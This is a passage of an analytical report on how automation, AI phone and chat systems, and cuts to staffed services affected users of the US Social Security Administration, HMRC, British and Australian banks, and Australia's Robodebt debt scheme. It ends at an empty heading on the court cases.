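SSA reports that its average speed of answer fell to 5.6 minutes in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, from 28 minutes two years earlier, and that nobody got a busy signal in the last six months. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) also gives the agency's claim that call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls. From October to April, automation served 37% of the callers who got any service and handled 27% of all calls received, so the 40% is probably a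 share of callers served. The agency's description covers ordinary call-centre technology as well as AI.

The Social Security Administration (2026) reports an average of 0.6 minutes for July 2026 alone and calls this a 98% reduction from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024. But 34 minutes was the average for only seven months of that year, so the agency is comparing its best month with a bad period. Comparing full years is fairer and still shows a large reduction of 80%.

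SSA's average still leaves out the time people wait for a callback. An average of 0.6 minutes could therefore mean that staff now answer nearly everyone at once, or that 97 callers out of 100 accepted a callback and the other three held for 20 minutes. SSA could show which is closer to the truth by publishing the wait for callbacks. Other evidence favours the agency. Its answer rate rose from 48% in the first seven months of fiscal 2025 to 75% in the same months of fiscal 2026, and staff on the national line served 31% more people.

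In spring 2025, SSA's website still published the missing figures, showing current waits on hold and for a callback, and how many people were in each queue. Star Tribune's *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics* reports that the agency then took these down. Bisignano told members of Congress that the figures were discouraging and might put people off calling. A posted wait of two hours might do that, but people need to know about it to choose between calling, using the website and driving to an office. Without a published callback time, outsiders also cannot check whether the agency's best months were as good as they look. Bisignano did agree to the inspector general's audit.

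### Local offices

In July 2025 SSA said that it was lending only a small share of its local staff to the national line and that this would not disrupt local services (Michigan Public, 2025). A union representative who worked in a Staten Island office said stress was at a maximum. By February 2026 the agency was also moving benefits-processing staff to the phones (Nextgov/FCW, *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones*, 2026). Their union expected claims to pile up.

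Some work suffered. The share of disability appointments held within 28 days fell from nearly 90% earlier in 2025 to 66% in December, according to internal data obtained by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Romig and O'Connor add that the number of people waiting for a disability appeal hearing rose by 24% in about a year. But undecided first applications for disability benefits fell by 32% between April 2024 and April 2026, and the average wait at local offices fell from 30 minutes to 21. Outside observers disagree about whether service has improved overall, according to The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*, though some independent ones think it has, at least a little.

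In late 2025 the Social Security Administration reportedly planned to halve visits to its local offices within a year (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers seek details behind SSA plan to slash office visits*, 2025). Over the first seven months of that year, visits fell by only 5%. Most people who used the offices evidently still needed or preferred them, despite the agency's AI telephone program and expanding website.

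In July 2026 the Social Security Administration's website listed offices in Alabama, Michigan, Pennsylvania and West Virginia that were giving help only by telephone "until further notice", according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to SSA re Reported Field Office Closures* (2026). Union representatives said that a few had been closed to visitors for more than a year because they lacked staff. Most of the offices affected by shortages are small and rural, so one or two absences can close them to visitors. The letter acknowledges that such closures also happened under earlier presidents of both parties.

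Automation can create a need for office visits. In April 2025 SSA introduced an automated fraud check on changes of bank details. If it detected anything unusual, people had to go to an office to prove their identity. A financial adviser in Houston told KFF Health News about a client whose payments stopped after her bank changed its routing number. The client borrowed money from her family and had to travel half an hour to an office to fix the problem. A beneficiary whose nearest office had closed to visitors would have had to travel further. The check may or may not have used AI, but a telephone program with 74 prepared answers could not have solved the client's problem.

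Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (December 4, 2026) reports that the Social Security Administration is now making some staff transfers permanent to improve its telephone service.

### Britain's closed helpline

HMRC's strategy was to send people to digital services first and keep its advisers for those who had complex questions or needed extra support. The National Audit Office (2024), which audits British government spending, reports that this shift was central to the savings HMRC had agreed with the government. The digital services were mainly web pages, online accounts and forms, so HMRC's experience shows the effects of removing staff from a service and is only indirect evidence about AI.

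In June 2023 HMRC closed its helpline for people who file their own tax returns, in a three-month trial. It gave two days' notice, according to City AM's *HMRC 'degrading' services and 'eroding' confidence, MPs warn*. *Public Accounts Committee* (2024), a submission to Parliament from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), criticises the trial for ignoring possible effects on tax compliance and revenue, and for giving too little thought to taxpayers.

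Those omissions matter because closing the helpline for a trial was certain to save advisers' time, whatever happened to the people who would have called. Some of them will have found the answer online, but others may have guessed, filed late or paid the wrong amount. To find out, HMRC would have had to compare the later tax returns of people who had lost the helpline with those of similar people who still had it.

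In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would close the same line from April to September every year and restrict two others. It halted the plan the next day, after protests.

### Whether HMRC let its telephone service fail

The phone lines that remained open during this period performed badly. Callers waited nearly 23 minutes on average in the first 11 months of the 2023–24 tax year, up from five minutes in 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office. HMRC answered 66.4% of attempts to speak to an adviser, against a target of 85%. It also cut off about 44,000 callers who had been waiting for 70 minutes, because its system could not handle so many people in the queue (Goundar, 2025, *HMRC castigated by MPs for cutting customers off calls*).

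The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found in *HMRC Customer Service and Accounts* (2025) that HMRC was too willing to let its telephone service fail. The committee's members were concerned that HMRC had "sought to degrade its telephone service to drive taxpayers to digital channels", as quoted by Civil Service World. Jim Harra, then the head of HMRC, called the claims about customer service "completely baseless". He said that waits had fallen by 17 minutes since the previous April and that HMRC would always answer the phone for people who needed extra help. The chair defended the committee's right to raise the concern (Markson (2025), in *PAC chair defends criticism of HMRC's customer service approach*).

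HMRC said it lacked the money to meet demand. Sopher + Co's *Parliamentary watchdog accuses HMRC of 'degrading' phone services* (2025) reports that the committee responded by blaming HMRC for failing to offer good enough digital services. Both could be right without anyone intending callers to suffer. An agency that expects a new website to reduce calls may agree to a smaller budget for advisers. If the calls keep coming, the queue grows, and managers who still expect people to move online have little reason to shorten it.

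The evidence fits this account fairly well. The National Audit Office found that digital services had relieved the pressure less than HMRC expected. One reason may be that many people were calling with questions a web page can't answer. According to CIOT's *PAC report criticises HMRC's customer service deterioration*, a study by two professional bodies found that more than a third of attempts to contact HMRC came from people chasing an existing enquiry. An earlier report by the committee blamed poor service on "conscious choices made by HMRC and HM Treasury", as quoted by Tax Journal, but did not use the language of sabotage. The committee's later suspicion that HMRC wanted the line to fail goes further than this evidence, but it is much harder to dispute that HMRC knew the line was failing and kept to its strategy.

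### Removing a service by degrading it

| | SSA | HMRC |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished | Some local offices closed to visitors "until further notice"; national line stayed open | One helpline closed for three months in 2023; plan for yearly closures withdrawn |
| Degraded | Long waits and busy signals until mid-2025, much shorter waits since | A third of attempts unanswered in 2023–24; shorter waits by January 2025 |
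| Made harder to find | An AI program answers first and callers must ask for a person | Callers directed to online guidance first |

Closing a helpline removes the alternative for everyone on the same day, while longer queues remove it for one group at a time, starting with people who can only call during a short break. When HMRC's system cut callers off after 70 minutes, even those willing to keep waiting lost the phone line as an alternative. Anyone who then went online was relying on the website because nothing else worked, although the helpline was officially open.

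Agencies may meet less resistance when they let a telephone service get worse than when they close it. HMRC's announced closure had a date and an official notice, and public anger stopped it within a day. An answer rate of 66% over a year involves no single decision that people can demand be reversed. Poor service also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because people driven online by the queue count as digital users, and their numbers can then seem to justify a smaller telephone service.

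A queue may be better than a closure if people with simple questions give up first and go online, leaving the line to those who need it. But waiting favors people with free time and stamina. Many of Dama's clients in Philadelphia have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them explain what is wrong, and they are probably among the first to give up.

Having a program answer calls before staff do removes the alternative in a different way, because callers have to know how to get past it. Soon after SSA launched its program, John McGing, a former employee of the agency, called on behalf of his son with a question about avoiding overpayments. The program gave him canned answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached an employee only when it malfunctioned. If a former employee could not work out how to reach a person, many other callers will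 not either. SSA could easily fix this by having the program offer to transfer callers to an employee after one failed answer. It could also publish how often callers ask for a person.

A decline in telephone service can be reversed quickly. SSA cut the average wait on hold from 64.5 minutes in June 2025 to 19 minutes in September, mostly by reassigning existing employees, which was possible because experienced staff remained in its local offices. Recovery takes longer once such staff have left, because a new claims representative typically needs two years to learn the work, according to Romig and O'Connor.

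### Whether automation frees staff for people who need them

Both agencies defend automation by saying it frees staff for harder cases. An SSA spokesperson told AARP that the voice program lets employees concentrate on more complex needs. The argument is good in principle, because if a program tells a million callers where their nearest office is, staff can take a million other calls from people like Dolores Taylor.

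SSA's figures partly support this. Staff on the national line and in local offices served 34.7 million callers from October 2025 to April 2026, 12% more than in the same months two years earlier, with a workforce 15% smaller. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agency simply replaced people with AI. On the national line, staff became easier to reach after automation expanded.

However, the agency had taken many of the extra people on that line from more complex work. Calls answered by staff at local offices fell by 20% over the two years, and the agency also moved benefit processors to the telephones. Some of them had only a few hours of training and no experience of serving the public, so a caller could reach a person who might be unable to resolve the matter. If automation had freed enough staff, the agency would have had less need to take them from the offices and processing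 centres that handle difficult cases.

A fair test would track the difficult cases. SSA could report how long it takes to correct a stopped payment and how many people have to contact it twice about the same problem, with separate figures for those who began with the AI program and those who began with an employee. The average speed of answer doesn't measure either. HMRC would need similar figures to support Harra's assurance about people who need extra help, particularly because about seven million people cannot use its online services, a figure Goundar cites from the committee's report.

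It also matters whether an agency loses staff before its automated services are ready. The Public Accounts Committee advised HMRC and the Treasury to keep the telephone lines properly staffed until digital services met taxpayers' needs, according to UKAuthority. SSA instead lost thousands of employees in 2025, while the voice program was still new, and hired fewer than 100 that year. In early 2026 it was reportedly planning to add about 1,000, at least 700 of them in customer service.

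## Bank branch closures and customer-service chatbots

British banks and building societies closed 6,872 branches, or 69% of the network, between January 2015 and June 2026, according to the consumer organisation Which? (2026). They did so even though their customers, unlike taxpayers, can switch to a rival, which ought to make banks reluctant to remove services that people want. The replacements for branches are mostly ordinary websites and apps. Customers usually encounter AI later, when they call or message the bank about a problem the app cannot solve.

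### Who still depends on a branch

In 2024, 18% of account holders visited a particular branch at least once a month, down from 40% in 2017, according to the *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks. Regular visits were more common among people aged 75 and over (30%), people in financial difficulty (24%) and people who are digitally excluded (40%). Only 7% of account holders used neither online banking nor an app, but the share was 17% among those aged 75 and over and 15% in households with an income below £15,000.

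Getting to a branch also became harder, especially for people in poor health and people in rural areas. The 2022 figures below come from subtracting the changes the FCA reports, so rounding may put them off by a point.

| Adults who found it difficult to get to a bank | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13% | 17% |
| Aged 75 and over | 21% | 26% |
| Household income below £15,000 | 18% | 22% |
| In poor health | 33% | 40% |
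| Living in Wales | 14% | 24% |
| Living in rural areas | 19% | 26% |

The wealth of the neighbourhood made almost no difference, with 17% reporting difficulty in the most deprived areas and 18% in the least deprived.

The FCA's 18% amounts to 9.7 million regular branch visitors. The Access to Banking Services Review, an independent inquiry that reported to the government in October 2026, concluded that far fewer adults, just over three million, regularly rely on in-person banking. The figures come from different evidence, but the gap suggests that many regular visitors could manage without a branch. The review also warned that help from family and friends hides some of the need. For example, if a woman pays her mother's bills through her mother's app, the mother appears to the bank to be a digital customer.

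In its *Access to Banking Services Review* (2026), written as evidence to that inquiry, Age UK objects to counting only people who rely totally on branches. Someone may bank online for years and need a branch once, after a death in the family. In 2022, the charity found that 27% of people over 65 banked mainly in person, rising to 58% of those aged 85 and over.

### Whether customers left before the branches did

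Banks say they close branches because customers have stopped using them. Santander, which plans to close 40 branches in 2026, says that 96% of customer transactions are now digital and that branch transactions have fallen sharply since 2019 (Which?, *Santander to close 40 branches in 2026*, 2026). The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a customer who makes 24 payments a month in the app and one at the counter makes 96% of their transactions digitally but is still a regular branch user by the FCA's definition. Counting transactions also gives a £5 transfer as much weight as a visit to report a fraud, and may leave out the visit entirely.

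Still, much of the decline reflects customer preference. App use among people aged 75 and over rose from 1% in 2017 to 41% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of people who checked their balance in a branch fell from 22% to 6%.

The number of regular customers per branch, however, barely changed. *Bank branch closures* (Wilson, 2017), a guide that Which? has kept up to date, lists yearly closures that imply Britain had about 8,800 branches at the start of 2017 and 4,000 in mid-2024. The FCA's surveys put regular visitors at 19.8 million in 2017 and 9.7 million in 2024, or about 2,300 and 2,400 per branch. This estimate is rough because it leaves out new branches and how often each person visited, but it doesn't suggest that the surviving branches were emptying. The totals are consistent both with banks closing branches as demand fell and with closures driving customers away.

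A bank can also cause some of the fall in a branch's use before closing it. Suppose a branch gets 1,000 visits a week, spread evenly over five days, and loses 100 of them because customers prefer the app. The bank then opens the branch on only three days. Of the 360 visits people would have made on the other two, half move to another day and half stop. The branch now gets 720 visits, and the bank can truthfully report a 28% fall in its closure notice, although customers' preferences account for only 10 points of it. Hundreds of British branches had cut their opening hours by 2019, according to Credit Connect's *Over a third of bank branches closed in five years* (2019). Removing a counter service likewise reduces visits from people who came for that service. Age UK points out that lower demand then weakens the commercial case for the remaining services.

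Banks could show how much of the fall in visits they caused by publishing visits per opening hour before and after each cut. Without those figures, the best evidence comes from branches that closed for reasons unrelated to local demand. In a 2019 paper, the economist Hoai-Luu Nguyen studied such closures after American bank mergers. When two large banks with branches in the same neighbourhood merge, the new bank often closes one, even if both were busy. Nguyen compared these neighbourhoods with others in the same county where two large banks also had branches but did not merge. After a closure, new lending to local small businesses fell by about $453,000 a year from a base of $4.7 million, or nearly 10%, and stayed lower for up to six years. The effect had disappeared by about six miles from the closed branch.

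Closing a branch can therefore reduce the use of a bank's services even where demand was healthy. The study measured business loans in the United States in the 2000s, when few firms had an online substitute for a loan officer who knew them. Its results would be a poor guide to how many British customers stop visiting a counter when its hours change, and nobody seems to have tested that as carefully.

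In the FCA's survey, 64% of British customers whose regular branch had closed said they used online or mobile banking more as a result. Another 18% went to a different branch of the same bank, 18% used a Post Office, 4% switched banks and 2% visited a shared banking hub. People could give several answers. When banks announce further closures, they cite the share of customers who bank digitally, and customers who moved online after losing a branch increase that share.

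In the same survey, 21% of account holders said they had lost a regular branch in the past year, which is more than the share who still visited one monthly. With roughly 2,400 regular visitors per branch and a few hundred closures a year, the true figure should be nearer 3%. Many respondents were probably remembering older closures, so their answers are better evidence of how people adapted to losing a branch than of how many lost one recently.

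The Access to Banking Services Review cites estimates that around 40% of consumers have been unable to reach a local in-person service after cuts, and that nearly one in five of them could not do the banking they needed. It lists financial losses, stress and risk-taking among the results and calls the harm "material and recurring".

### From the branch to an AI assistant

A customer whose branch closes typically starts with the app and turns to the telephone or a chat window if something goes wrong. Banks have put AI in these channels. In Britain, NatWest announced in March 2025 that it would work with OpenAI to improve Cora, its customer assistant. In November 2025, Lloyds said it would add an AI financial assistant to its app in 2026.

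Bank customers had trouble getting past chatbots before most chatbots used language models. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in June 2023 that all ten of the largest American commercial banks used chatbots, and that about 37% of the population had interacted with one in 2022. Most followed simple rules or matched keywords, and only some used language models. The bureau cited complaints from customers who got stuck in "doom loops" of irrelevant answers and could not reach a person. It also warned that a chatbot might fail to recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction, which would put the bank in breach of its legal duty to investigate. The complaints do not show how common these failures were, because customers whose questions the chatbot answered had no reason to complain.

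In August 2024 the CFPB said it would begin work on a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. It had not issued the rule when the administration changed in January 2025, and the next month its new acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work. The European Union, by contrast, gave consumers a right to human help with financial contracts they make online.

The technology has changed considerably since the 2023 report. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, now handles more than two million conversations a month on a system it built with Microsoft, according to Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*. A central AI agent identifies what each customer wants and routes the request. A conversational bot answers simple questions, and the system looks up current material before answering questions about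 public information. It follows a fixed procedure for regulated matters such as fraud disputes. If a customer's language suggests vulnerability, the system sends the conversation and a summary to a specialist, who receives suggested replies from an AI assistant.

On paper, this improves on the chatbots the CFPB described. The fixed procedure for disputes addresses the bureau's legal concern, and customers who reach a specialist should not have to explain everything again. Tarre describes no task that customers can do only through AI. But the AI determines who reaches a person quickly, so customers depend on it even when they only want a transfer.

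The hardest cases for a chatbot are customers who need help but don't sound as if they do. A man whose son is pressing him to move his savings may type a calm request, and an AI system that reads his messages may not know the son is in the room. A clerk in a branch can ask the son to wait outside. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Our response to HMTs call for evidence*, from the body that settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, argues that a private conversation in a branch may be essential where undue influence or domestic abuse is involved.

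CBA reports that about 84.6% of its self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. The figure would be more informative if the bank also published how many of those customers called or wrote again within a week. Some customers whose conversations were counted as resolved may have given up, as may some callers in the US Social Security Administration's count of automated calls.

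In Britain too, 26% of consumers in the FCA's survey found it difficult or impossible to reach the right person at a firm to resolve a query, according to HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026). The figure covers all channels, and the fieldwork took place in early 2024, before the newest AI assistants, so AI cannot be the main cause.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

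CBA had tried to cut staff at an earlier stage of this work. In June 2025 it put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line to ask callers what they needed and transfer them to a specialist where appropriate (iTnews, *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). In July it announced that 45 customer-service jobs were redundant. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*).

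Staff said the opposite. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because it said the bank had repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. In August, a few days before the next hearing, CBA withdrew the cuts and apologised. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

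CBA and the union explained the mistake differently. CBA told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", without mentioning calls. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would last for several months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen.

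Both claims about calls could be true, because the bot may have dealt with 2,000 calls a week while other causes added more than that. A month or two of call totals isn't enough to separate the bot's effect from that of a busy season. To estimate the bot's effect, the bank would have had to compare the number of calls its staff received with the number they would have received without it, for example by sending a random share of callers straight to a person.

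The claimed saving of 2,000 calls a week was also small. Tarre puts the contact centre's load at about 50,000 calls a day, or 350,000 in a seven-day week, so 2,000 calls is about 0.6%. Information Age gives the centre's staff as 2,400, or about 146 calls a week per employee. On those figures, 2,000 calls would be work for about 14 people, or about 19 if the 50,000 applies only to weekdays. These numbers come from different dates, and the bot might have saved further time by shortening the calls that staff still took. But even if the bank was right about the 2,000 calls, they are far too few to explain 45 redundancies.

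Employees were able to expose the error because they could see the queue and had a union and a tribunal to take the matter to. Callers could not have done so, since each knew only that their own call had taken a long time. The timing also helped because the staff were still there when the bank reversed its decision. If they had left in July, longer queues might have pushed more callers to hang up or accept the bot's answer, and the drop in calls reaching staff would have seemed to confirm the bank's claim.

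None of this shows that the bot gave bad answers. CBA has continued to use AI, and in July 2026 it was preparing to extend its routing agent beyond the retail bank, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. That November, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts involving AI and offshoring (The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) previewed the hearings).

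### Banking hubs and the right to cash

A British law passed in June 2023 protects local access to cash when bank branches close. Since September 2024, the FCA has required banks closing a branch to assess the effect on that access and fill any significant gaps. A cash machine, a Post Office or a shared hub can be enough. The FCA can delay a closure until the replacement is ready, but it cannot keep a branch open indefinitely. HM Treasury's *Access to Banking Services Review Call for Evidence* (2026) confirms that no equivalent protection exists for other in-person banking services.

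The shared hubs do more than the law requires. Post Office staff run a counter where customers of all the major banks can withdraw and deposit money or pay bills. Employees of the banks with the most local customers take turns staffing a private room, often one day a week each. Which? counted 240 hubs in mid-2026, with about 40 more on the way.

| Service | Protected by the cash rules | At a Post Office | At a banking hub |
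|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing and depositing cash | Yes | Yes | Yes, every weekday |
| Help with fraud, a bereavement or a power of attorney | No | No | Yes, when the customer's own bank is there |
| Opening an account or changing a standing order | No | No | Not guaranteed; an advisory panel asked for both in 2024 |

The rules thus protect the service that is easiest to replace with a machine and leave out those that most often need a person. A shopkeeper who deposits the day's takings may find a hub better than the old branch, since it serves customers of every major bank. But a woman who finds on a Tuesday that someone has emptied her account may learn that her bank's employee comes on Fridays, or not at all if the bank has few customers in the town. Meanwhile, she has the telephone and the app, and perhaps an AI agent that has to recognise how urgent her case is.

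This may change, because on November 16, 2026 the government accepted the review's central recommendation and promised to legislate for access to in-person banking. It has not yet decided what counts as reasonable access. Age UK proposes that 95% of people should have key services within one mile in towns and three miles in the countryside. According to HM Treasury, 79.6% of people were within three miles of a large bank's branch in 2025, down from 87% in 2022. A distance standard would be easy to enforce, but it would not help someone who lives half a mile from a hub and cannot walk there. The review also argued that better telephone and digital banking could reduce the number of people who need a branch, and some of that improvement could well come from AI.

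### Whether customers can switch

Customers who dislike all this can move to another bank, and many people do switch. *The most popular bank to switch to* (Flanagan) reports that Britain's switching service completed 1.2 million switches in the year to August 2026, and *Thousands of Brits switch to Nationwide, Barclays and NatWest* (Dhanjal, 2026) reports that switching has since reached a record high. Nationwide has promised not to close branches until 2030, which gives people a real choice in the roughly 600 places where it has a branch. *Natwest to pump £50m into branches after shuttering a thousand* (Norman, 2026) reports that NatWest has now promised to close no more branches until at least 2029 and to spend £50 million on its network. Competition for customers who want branches may be one reason for this, and the prospect of legislation may be another.

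Yet only 4% of the people in the FCA's survey who had lost their regular branch switched banks because of it. Some were content with the app, and others had nowhere better to go. According to Which?, nearly six million people live in 55 parliamentary constituencies without a branch, and another 10.5 million live in constituencies with only one. Each bank that closed its branches there could say that customers were free to leave, which may have been true when the first bank closed, but once the last branch has gone, customers who switch only get a different app.

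Being forced to switch banks can also put a customer in a weaker position. Diana Bonfim, Gil Nogueira and Steven Ongena studied Portuguese firms that moved to a new bank after their branch closed. Firms that switch usually get a lower interest rate on their loans, but these firms did not. Personal current accounts work differently from business loans, and a household that switches may receive a cash bonus.

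Switching banks does not solve some problems, even where other banks still have good branches. Age UK quotes someone whose mother wanted to move her savings into her current account after her bank closed its local branch. The mother rarely leaves the house, is hard of hearing, avoids the telephone and does not use the internet. Another bank might suit her better in future, but she would still have to deal with this one to get her savings out.

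## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Unlike bank customers, benefit recipients in Australia could not switch to another provider, and a scheme known as Robodebt even reached people who had stopped claiming years before. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services used it to work out whether people had been overpaid and to demand the money back. The scheme used a fixed formula, not machine learning. It produced A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in an overview chapter reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

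### Checks before 2015

The department had compared benefit records with tax records for years. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year, while people on benefits declared their earnings every fortnight. If the totals differed, the person might have under-declared their income, or there could be an innocent explanation.

Staff reviewed about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year, choosing the largest ones and those most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If the discrepancy remained unexplained, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these checks. Officers sometimes estimated fortnightly income by averaging, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual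 earnings.

### The government's case for the scheme

This method left most discrepancies unexamined. The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years, and at 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed 43 years to review them. The government had come to power in 2013 promising to control the budget. It expected Robodebt to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a wider package of measures would save over five years.

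It was reasonable to pursue overpayments, since people who had been overpaid generally owed the money, and asking them to explain a discrepancy was already normal practice. An online form seemed a cheap way to ask many more of them. Officials later added that they averaged income only as a last resort, when someone had not used the chance to provide better information.

The savings estimate was weak. It assumed gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each, although many discrepancies did not involve a debt. Officers had also already reviewed the most promising files, so the remaining ones would probably yield less. The Royal Commission found that the government had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size.

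### From tax record to debt

The scheme went through several versions, but the basic procedure was as follows.

1. A computer compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared while on benefits.
2. If the figures differed, the department sent the person a letter with instructions to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, confirmed the employer's figure or could not explain the difference, the system spread that figure evenly over the period of employment. This was often the entire year of 26 fortnights.
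4. For each fortnight on benefit, the system checked whether the averaged income was more than the person could earn without losing any benefit. If so, it treated part of the benefit as an overpayment.
5. The department demanded repayment, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the money from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or send debt collectors.

Averaging conflicted with the law, which based each fortnightly payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight. Parliament had designed benefits this way so that people would get help when they had little or no income, even if they had been well paid earlier in the year.

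Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 a fortnight. Real rates varied by benefit and year, but for simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
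|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not applicable | A$150 |
| False overpayment | None | A$350 |

The reduction is (800 − 100) × 0.5 = A$350 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$4,550, and the 10% penalty brings the total to A$5,005. But she declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

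A man who earned A$800 in all 26 fortnights and hid his earnings during the 13 he spent on benefit would have the same yearly total as the woman, but he really would owe A$4,550. An official could not tell the two apart from the tax record alone, but could do so with a few payslips.

Her debt would also have disappeared if the employer had reported the exact dates she worked, because the system would then have spread the A$20,800 over the right 13 fortnights. But employers only had to report the financial year. Averaging could also miss real overpayments. If someone on benefits earned A$200 every second fortnight and declared none of it, their average of A$100 would fall within the allowance and produce no debt.

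The formula was most accurate for people with steady jobs all year, who were the least likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, says in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to its errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

### Moving the burden of proof

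Someone who claims that another person owes them money normally has to prove it. Robodebt instead treated the averaged figure as correct unless the recipient could show otherwise. One argument for such a rule is that people know where they have worked, and tax authorities commonly expect taxpayers to keep records. But taxpayers know about that duty in advance, whereas the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and the scheme went back about five years.

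The department could also get the evidence much more easily, because it had legal powers to demand pay records from employers, while recipients could only ask for them. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients were embarrassed to let an old boss know they had been on benefits.

Under the rule, not replying also counted as evidence of a debt, though people had many innocent reasons for not replying. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, which could be years out of date, or to online accounts that people no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the new online system.

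Replying could be just as costly. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. Many confirmed the amount because the yearly total was right, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it. The woman in the example could have ended up with a false debt by truthfully confirming her earnings.

The Royal Commission found that staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The website sometimes deleted income people had already declared, counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name appeared in two forms, or stopped working entirely. The department had put off testing its screens with users until 2017, after the launch. It then had to hire many short-term workers to handle enquiries, which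 reduced the savings that had justified moving everything online.

People who used the website had to rely on it because the department no longer had an officer contact them and check with their employer. Those who never received the letter did not use the system, but it could still put them in debt.

### Why the warnings failed

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, that the plan would require new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. Cabinet therefore approved the scheme without seeing the lawyers' main objection. Asking parliament for a new law would have been awkward, because the law would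 have had to change the rules retrospectively for benefits people had already received.

Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, also expressed reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Other public servants told the commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the 2015 pilots, which had shown how few people would respond.

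The number of letters rose from about 1,000 in the last part of a limited trial to 20,000 a week. By December newspapers were reporting false debts, debt collectors contacting people who had not yet heard of any debt, and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister for human services about the inaccuracy of averaging and the difficulty of finding old records. In response, ministers defended the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money. The department did pause the online system in January 2017, but only to improve how it worked for recipients, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

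The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, was then well placed to stop the scheme. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but initially withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, officials said the plan had since changed to let people correct the tax figures, although the original plan had also allowed this. The Ombudsman accepted the explanation and reported in April 2017 that the system's rules followed the law. The online system resumed, and for the next two years ministers cited the report as proof that averaging was lawful.

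Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, although the department's notices did not explain how it had calculated a debt. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove that someone owed money. The department corrected the debts in those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else. If the department disagreed with the rulings, it should have referred them to Social Services to consider an appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients could not easily find out about these rulings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing decisions that involve significant points of law.

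In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department neither asked for a final version nor acted on the draft, and the scheme continued for another 15 months. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments finalise such drafts within three months or record why they had not.

Most of these warnings went to people who had reasons to continue the scheme. They had promised savings and defended it in public, and stopping it would have meant admitting that earlier debts were unlawful. Outside bodies that might have forced a decision relied largely on information from the departments.

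### The court cases and the refunds

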